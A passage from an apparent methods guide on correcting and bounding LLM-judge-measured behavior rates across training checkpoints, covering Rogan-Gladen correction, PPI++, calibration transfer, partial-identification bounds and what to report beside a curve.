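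Math is a more worrying case for training curves because the usual diagnostic looked acceptable. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. In math the difference was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, which includes zero. The shared correction still turned a near-tie into a clear loss for Gemma. By Fiedler's formula, the mismatch in error rates accounts for about 5.4 points of the 7.3-point error in Gemma's estimated accuracy, and chance in the labeled sample accounts for the rest.

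The judge's recall and false-positive rate differed between models more clearly than J did. In math, recall was 6.0 points lower for Gemma (2.1 to 9.9), but the difference in J was less certain because it also included noise from specificity. In engineering, the false-positive rate was 15.9 points higher for Gemma (7.3 to 24.5), yet the interval for the difference in J again included zero. J can also stay the same while both rates change. If recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.20, J is 0.70 at both checkpoints, but a shared correction based on the early checkpoint overstates the late rate by 0.10/0.70, or 14 points. Researchers should therefore compare recall (s) and the false-positive rate (f) as well as J.

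### When one labeled sample can serve a whole run

Shared calibration needs fewer reference labels. Collecting 1,000 at each of 20 checkpoints takes 20,000 labels, while a shared correction needs only the first 1,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that for a shared correction to be valid, the annotator's label must depend only on the true label, so that s and f are the same in the labeled sample and in the new data. The true rate may change freely. The paper considers this condition plausible when the judge and its prompt stay fixed. It also notes that calibration samples are expensive to collect, while new data often arrive in batches with different true rates.

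Under that condition, Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over prediction-powered inference. If the labels come from a checkpoint with a true rate of 25%, the new checkpoint has a true rate of 50%, and J is 0.6, Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%. Prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 gives 40%, which recovers only 60% of the change.

The condition fails when some feature of the text affects how the annotator labels traces with the same correct label, and training changes how common that feature is among those traces. Trace length, stock phrases and checks written as code can all be such features. The paper acknowledges that response length or style could invalidate a shared correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes a similar point about judges that report probabilities, whose calibration depends on the distribution of cases.

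The first paper suggests estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and then combining them. Suppose the false-positive rate is 2% for short traces and 12% for long ones throughout training. If the share of long traces among those without the behavior grows from 10% to 80%, the overall false-positive rate rises from 3% to 10%. Correcting the two groups separately removes this distortion. But an early sample contains few long traces for estimating the 12% rate, and long traces from late in the run may contain phrases that early ones did not.

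A small labeled sample from the late checkpoint can test a shared correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* makes such a test central to its procedure and repeats it for each new system or time period. Researchers keep the calibration if the calibrated scores match the reference labels on average; otherwise, they recalibrate or decline to report a level. In the false rise, labeling 200 random late traces would give a rate of about 10%, give or take 4 points, which is incompatible with the corrected estimate of 18.2%. With a sample of this size, passing the test would rule out only errors larger than 4 points.

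### Which traces to label

Error rates measured on a convenient set of traces can be wrong for the traces in the graph. If people label mostly short traces because they are quicker to read, and the annotator does better on short traces, the measured recall will be too high and the correction too small.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), the content-moderation study cited earlier, describes how Pinterest avoids this. Each day, the company samples content with known probabilities and has a language model label it to estimate the share of views that went to violating content. People check a random subset of that sample, and each checked item keeps its weight from the main estimate, so the error rates apply to the quantity on the graph. For a training curve, this means drawing the reference sample from the same problems, with the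 same number of attempts per problem and the same exclusions. If the curve gives every problem equal weight, the error rates should too.

Pinterest samples more heavily from content that a separate model scores as risky. In the team's simulation of rare violations, weighting the sample by that score narrowed the intervals around the estimate by about 46% compared with weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. Oversampling traces that probably contain a rare behavior can also widen the intervals if the sampling favors those traces too strongly.

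As a rule of thumb, the company applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the apparent rate, or when the measured bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. The false rise would have met the first condition from the start, because the false-positive rate of 2% was almost a fifth of the apparent rate of 10.8%. For rare behaviors, most of the uncertainty in the correction comes from f, so Dobi and colleagues decide how many items to check mainly by how many non-violating ones they need.

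### Spreading the labels over checkpoints

With a fixed number of labels, researchers have to choose between precise estimates at a few checkpoints and rough estimates at many. Suppose they have 1,000 labels for 20 checkpoints, and the true rate is about 10%. If they use 50 labels at each checkpoint, they can estimate the change from first to last to within about 12 points from the reference labels alone. If they instead use 500 at the first checkpoint and 500 at the last, the margin is about 4 points, and PPI++ would narrow it further.

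Labeling samples from only the first and last checkpoints is the best way to find out whether the behavior became more common over the run, and it requires no assumption about how the error rates changed in between. However, it doesn't show when the change happened. To correct the middle of the curve, researchers have to assume something about the error rates there.

One option is to assume that recall and the false-positive rate change smoothly during training. Researchers label some traces at several checkpoints, fit a curve for each rate against training step, and apply the Rogan-Gladen correction at each checkpoint with the fitted values. The estimates at each checkpoint then also draw on labels from neighboring checkpoints. The maximum likelihood adjustment that TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested could combine the fitting and the correction, with a model that lets the errors depend on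 variables including training step and trace length.

The assumption that error rates change smoothly fails when something in the run changes abruptly, as when DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length limit doubled. Suppose the false-positive rate in the false-rise example jumped from 2% to 10% before the midpoint, but researchers labeled samples only at the endpoints and interpolated linearly. They would use a rate of 6% at the midpoint and get a corrected value of (0.18 − 0.06)/(0.90 − 0.06), or 14.3%. The corrected curve would rise and then fall, although the true rate never changed. Labeling samples just before and after any known change in the training setup would prevent this. Researchers can also leave one middle checkpoint's labels out of the fit and check whether the fitted error rates match those measured from the labels.

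Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use labels from other tasks without assuming that the annotator makes the same errors on each one. Averaging the corrections from several tasks is biased if those errors differ. Instead, they learn from the other tasks how the annotator's scores relate to reference labels, then correct the result with the target task's own labels. They note that the same approach could work across time.

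They prove that rescaling and shifting the annotator's scores with information from other tasks gives no more precision than PPI++ in large samples. A yes-or-no label has only two values, so any recalibration of it amounts to rescaling and shifting. To gain precision from other checkpoints' labels with their method, researchers would need the annotator to return a graded score, such as its confidence that the trace contains the behavior.

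## Bounding a trend when error rates are uncertain

Most published behavior curves lack reference labels, and even a careful study may have labels from only a few checkpoints. Researchers then don't know the annotator's exact error rates, but they may be able to defend a range for each, such as recall between 0.70 and 0.95. Those ranges bound the behavior's true rate at each checkpoint, and therefore how much it could have changed between checkpoints.

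Suppose the apparent rate p rises from 10% to 25%. At both checkpoints, the annotator's recall s is between 0.70 and 0.95, and its false-positive rate f is between 0.01 and 0.08. The Rogan-Gladen formula estimates the true rate as (p − f)/(s − f). This estimate falls as s or f rises, because higher recall means the annotator missed fewer cases and a higher false-positive rate means more of its positive labels are wrong. The lowest possible true rate at each checkpoint therefore comes from setting s and f to the top of their ranges, and the highest from setting both to the bottom.

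| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | 10% | 25% |
| Lowest true rate (s = 0.95, f = 0.08) | 2.3% | 19.5% |
| Highest true rate (s = 0.70, f = 0.01) | 13.0% | 34.8% |

The smallest possible rise is 6.5 points, from 13.0% to 19.5%, which happens if recall improved from 0.70 to 0.95 while the false-positive rate grew from 0.01 to 0.08. The largest is 32.5 points, from 2.3% to 34.8%. The behavior therefore became more common, though by how much is very uncertain. This conclusion holds even if the error rates changed between checkpoints, as long as they stayed within their ranges.

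The direction of the change becomes uncertain once the upper limit on the late false-positive rate passes about 0.145. With a limit of 0.15, the lowest possible late true rate drops to 12.5%, and the change lies between −0.5 and +32.5 points.

Sampling error widens the range. With 1,000 independent traces per checkpoint, the 95% limits on the rise are about 2.4 and 36.9 points. Running the annotator on more traces would narrow these limits toward 6.5 and 32.5 points, but no further.

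### Which quantities to limit

Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, showed that researchers can often bound a quantity even when data errors prevent them from determining it exactly. Molinari extended the idea to misclassified categories in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data* (2008). The observed share of each category depends on the true shares and on a table of misclassification probabilities, so anything researchers know about those probabilities narrows the possible true shares. For a yes-or-no label, recall and the false-positive rate determine the whole table. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies the approach to language models, using validated confidence limits on their sensitivity and specificity.

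A disagreement about COVID-19 shows why it matters which quantities researchers bound. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) bounded the share of people who had caught the virus, even though few had been tested and the tests missed some infections. Assuming that between 60% and 90% of negative results were correct, they found that the share in Illinois on April 6, 2020 was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

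Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, objected that this assumption already restricts the infection rate. If at most 90% of negative results are correct, then at least 10% of the people who test negative have the virus, whatever the data. Suppose 10% of tests are positive. The assumption then puts the infection rate among tested people between 19% and 46%. It also implies that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considered far too low. Stoye instead assumed a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95, the same range as for recall in the example above. With no false positives, that puts the infection rate among tested people between 10.5% and 14.3%.

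Researchers bounding a behavior curve should set ranges for recall and the false-positive rate. If they set ranges for precision, or for the share of negative labels that are correct, they would be assuming something about the true rate they are trying to find.

### How far the errors must move to explain a rise

Researchers can also calculate how much the annotator's error rates would have had to change to produce the whole trend. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) develops the general version of this calculation, which finds the weakest assumptions that still support a given conclusion.

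Take the same rise from 10% to 25%, and suppose that recall was 0.90 and the false-positive rate 0.02 at the early checkpoint. The early true rate was then 9.1%. If the true rate and recall both stayed the same, the false-positive rate must have increased by

Δf = Δp/(1 − π) = 0.15/0.909,

or 16.5 points, which takes it to about 0.185. Better recall could not have done the same, because even perfect recall would lift the apparent rate only to 10.9%.

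If both error rates changed, they explain the whole rise when the late false-positive rate f and late recall s satisfy f = 0.275 − 0.1s. The false-positive rate would have to reach 0.175 if recall became perfect, and 0.215 if recall fell to 0.60. Ruling out a late false-positive rate of 0.175 or more therefore shows that at least part of the rise is real, whatever happened to recall.

The same calculation works for a flat curve. Suppose the apparent rate stays at 10% while the true rate doubles from 9.1% to 18.2%. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.02, recall must have dropped from 0.90 to 0.46. A lower false-positive rate alone could not have kept the apparent rate at 10%, because with recall still at 0.90, even eliminating false positives would leave an apparent rate of 16.4%.

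When a behavior is rare and the annotator starts with few false positives, an increase in false positives can create a false rise, and a drop in recall can hide a real one. It therefore makes sense to check the false-positive rate first if a rising curve looks doubtful, or recall if a flat one does. In the OLMo-3 audit, a drop in the judge's false-positive rate hid a rise, but there the rate started high, at about 25%.

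In *Apriel-Reasoner*, verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps. By the reverse calculation, a false-positive rate only about 3 points higher after training would explain the whole rise. GPT-5.4 could have produced that increase by labeling about one in eight of the steps it would previously have called non-productive as verification instead. The two categories are easy to confuse, so the rise in verification remains unproven.

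The paper also reports that verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining together rose from about 11% to 17% of steps. For annotation error to explain this rise, the annotator's false-positive rate for the combined group would have to increase by about 6 points. This result is somewhat stronger because confusing one of these behaviors with another doesn't affect the total. It is still not secure, because the OLMo-3 judge's false-positive rate changed by roughly 10 points.

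### Do wide ranges make every trend uncertain?

Large changes can hold up even when the ranges for the error rates are wide, though a skeptic can always widen the ranges until a trend might be false. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that the rate of verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from almost 0% to about 50%. Even if GPT-4o's late recall was 0.95 and its late false-positive rate was 0.15, the late true rate would be about 44%. Apriel-Reasoner's smaller changes need much tighter limits on the error rates, since a reported change of three points requires better evidence than a change of fifty.

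If recall is higher than the false-positive rate, the false-positive rate at a checkpoint cannot exceed the apparent rate there, because the apparent rate is a weighted average of the two. For example, an apparent rate of 4% rules out a false-positive rate of 8%.

Other limits must come from evidence about the annotator. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests using earlier studies of misreporting, administrative records and theory. For a training curve, the best source is a labeled sample from the same run. Suppose the annotator finds 90 of 100 real cases and wrongly flags 3 of 150 other traces at each checkpoint. The 95% intervals are then about 0.83 to 0.94 for recall and 0.007 to 0.057 for the false-positive rate. Within these ranges, the apparent rise from 10% to 25% corresponds to a true rise of about 10 to 25 points, before allowing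 for sampling error in the apparent rates.

Those limits rely on four intervals, and the chance that all four contain their true values is about 81%. Using 98.75% intervals instead would raise it to about 95%. If the labeled traces are a random sample of each checkpoint, PPI++ will usually give a more precise estimate from the same labels. Ranges are more useful for the checkpoints in between, which have no labeled traces.

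Tool logs and planted cases from the same run can also inform the ranges. Error rates from other models' outputs are a weaker guide. Researchers should choose the ranges before calculating the result, so that they don't adjust the ranges until the trend looks certain. They should also make the ranges too wide rather than too narrow. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses limits on a judge's error rates in a statistical test, warns that the test may produce too many false findings if the judge's error rates exceed those limits.

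### Assuming that errors change slowly

The share of people who have ever had the virus cannot fall, so Manski and Molinari narrowed their limits by applying the lower limit for each day to every later day. But a behavior can become less common between checkpoints, and assuming that it can't would presuppose the direction of the trend. Researchers can instead make assumptions about how the annotator's error rates at different checkpoints are related.

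*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes Manski and Pepper's way of doing this. Researchers often assume that a quantity is approximately constant over time without saying how close to constant it needs to be. Manski and Pepper instead set an explicit limit, δ, on how much the quantity can change. A δ of zero means the quantity is constant, and a larger δ gives a wider range of answers.

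The table applies this to the rise from 10% to 25%. In every row, recall lies between 0.70 and 0.95 and the false-positive rate between 0.01 and 0.08.

| Additional assumption | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|
| None | +6.5 to +32.5 points |
| Recall changes by at most 5 points and the false-positive rate by at most 2 | +13.8 to +26.7 points |
| Neither error rate changes | +16.0 to +24.2 points |

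Limiting the change in error rates removes about half of the uncertainty, even though the researchers know no more about the rates at either checkpoint. The two limits still need to be justified. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that tighter limits of this kind always give narrower answers, but that their credibility depends on the case. Here, the evidence for them could come from labels at several checkpoints or from the rewriting test described earlier.

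An error rate that changes slowly can still change a lot over a full run. Suppose the labels give a false-positive rate of 2% at the first checkpoint, and the rate can change by at most 1 percentage point between neighboring checkpoints. After 17 intervals it could have reached 19%, which is more than enough to explain the whole rise in the earlier example. The assumption is therefore more useful for comparing nearby checkpoints than for comparing the two ends of a run. Labeling later checkpoints as well tightens the bound. In a run with 20 intervals and labels at the start, middle and end, no checkpoint is more than five intervals from a labeled one. If all three samples give a false-positive rate of 2%, the rate cannot have exceeded 7% at any checkpoint. As with interpolated error rates, a sudden change in the training setup would undermine the assumption.

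### Constrained maximum likelihood

Limits on error rates can also improve a single best estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines a small set of outputs labeled by both humans and a judge with a much larger set labeled only by the judge. For an output with both labels, the four possible pairs of labels have probabilities πs, π(1 − s), (1 − π)f and (1 − π)(1 − f). For any other output, the judge's label is positive with probability f + Jπ. The method finds the π, s and f that make the observed counts most likely, while keeping s and f within set limits.

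The limits can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculated them from the human labels. They used 75% credible intervals, which are ranges with a 75% probability of containing the error rate, given the labels and no prior preference for any value. More labels give tighter limits. There is only about a 56% chance that both intervals contain the true values, so the limits steady the estimate but don't guarantee a range for the true rate.

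The team tested the method on simulated data and on two main sets of real data. In one, the method estimated how often a small language model was wrong when classifying comments for toxicity. In the other, it estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which is roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would bring. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxicity data and 30% on the safety data.

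Shen and colleagues also analyzed the effect of wrong limits in the simpler case where researchers fix s and f at single values. The estimate is then biased, and collecting more labels of both kinds doesn't remove the bias. When 10% of outputs are failures, an error in f causes nine times as much bias as an equal error in s. For example, if the true values are s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, with 500 human-labeled outputs and 10,000 labeled only by the judge, setting f one percentage point too low makes the estimated failure rate about one percentage point too high. As the ratio of judge-only labels to human labels grows, the bias approaches the error that Fiedler derived for a shared Rogan-Gladen correction.

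For a training curve, the main restriction is that both sets of outputs must come from the same model. Researchers who have labels from every checkpoint could use this method instead of PPI++ and probably gain a little precision. Reusing limits from an early checkpoint could bring back the false trend they were trying to remove. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work, and their theory does not cover limits calculated from the same labels as the estimate.

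### When the annotator flags nothing

When the apparent rate p is zero, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the error rates, so it cannot correct for missed cases. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic check on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The possible range of recall determines how tightly a count of zero flags limits the true rate. With no flags in 100 conversations, the 95% upper limit on the apparent rate is 3.7%. If recall is at least 0.70, the true rate is at most 3.7%/0.70, or about 5%. If recall could be as low as 0.25, the limit rises to about 15%, and if recall could be zero, the count puts no limit on the true rate. The check had caught none of the 23 defects, so its recall could have been zero.

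The cause was the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the check failed none of those 125 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The scoring rubric had no category for such problems, and the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice".

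A behavior curve could go wrong in the same way if a script discarded labels it could not parse, or if the prompt offered no category for the behavior. Researchers who find a rate of zero should read some of the annotator's raw output and run a few planted cases through the whole pipeline. If the raw output mentions the behavior, they can use those mentions as labels instead, measure their error rates, and correct for them.

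### What to report beside the curve

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* observes that evaluations typically give the judge's raw rate without a confidence interval. A paper with a behavior curve should report more:

- The behavior's definition, the annotator's exact version and full prompt, and the number of traces at each checkpoint for which it returned no usable label.
- The apparent rate at each checkpoint, with the number of traces and a confidence interval that allows for repeated attempts at the same problem.
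- For each checkpoint with reference labels, the numbers of real cases found, real cases missed, false alarms and correct negatives, along with how the researchers chose the traces. An overall agreement figure is not a substitute.
- The assumed ranges for recall and the false-positive rate at the checkpoints being compared, the evidence for them, and the resulting range for the change in the true rate.
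- How far the error rates would have to move to overturn the conclusion.

Ameur and colleagues recommend correcting a rate only when the labeled sample covers the system being measured and the judge is informative. Otherwise, they recommend reporting a set of possible values. On a training curve, that means plotting corrected points at the labeled checkpoints and a band of possible values between them. A smooth corrected line through every checkpoint would overstate what the researchers know.

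Readers can do the reverse calculation for published curves, since it needs only two apparent rates and a plausible guess at the starting error rates. If the result is a shift of two or three points, the next step is to label some traces, which is possible only if the researchers saved them.
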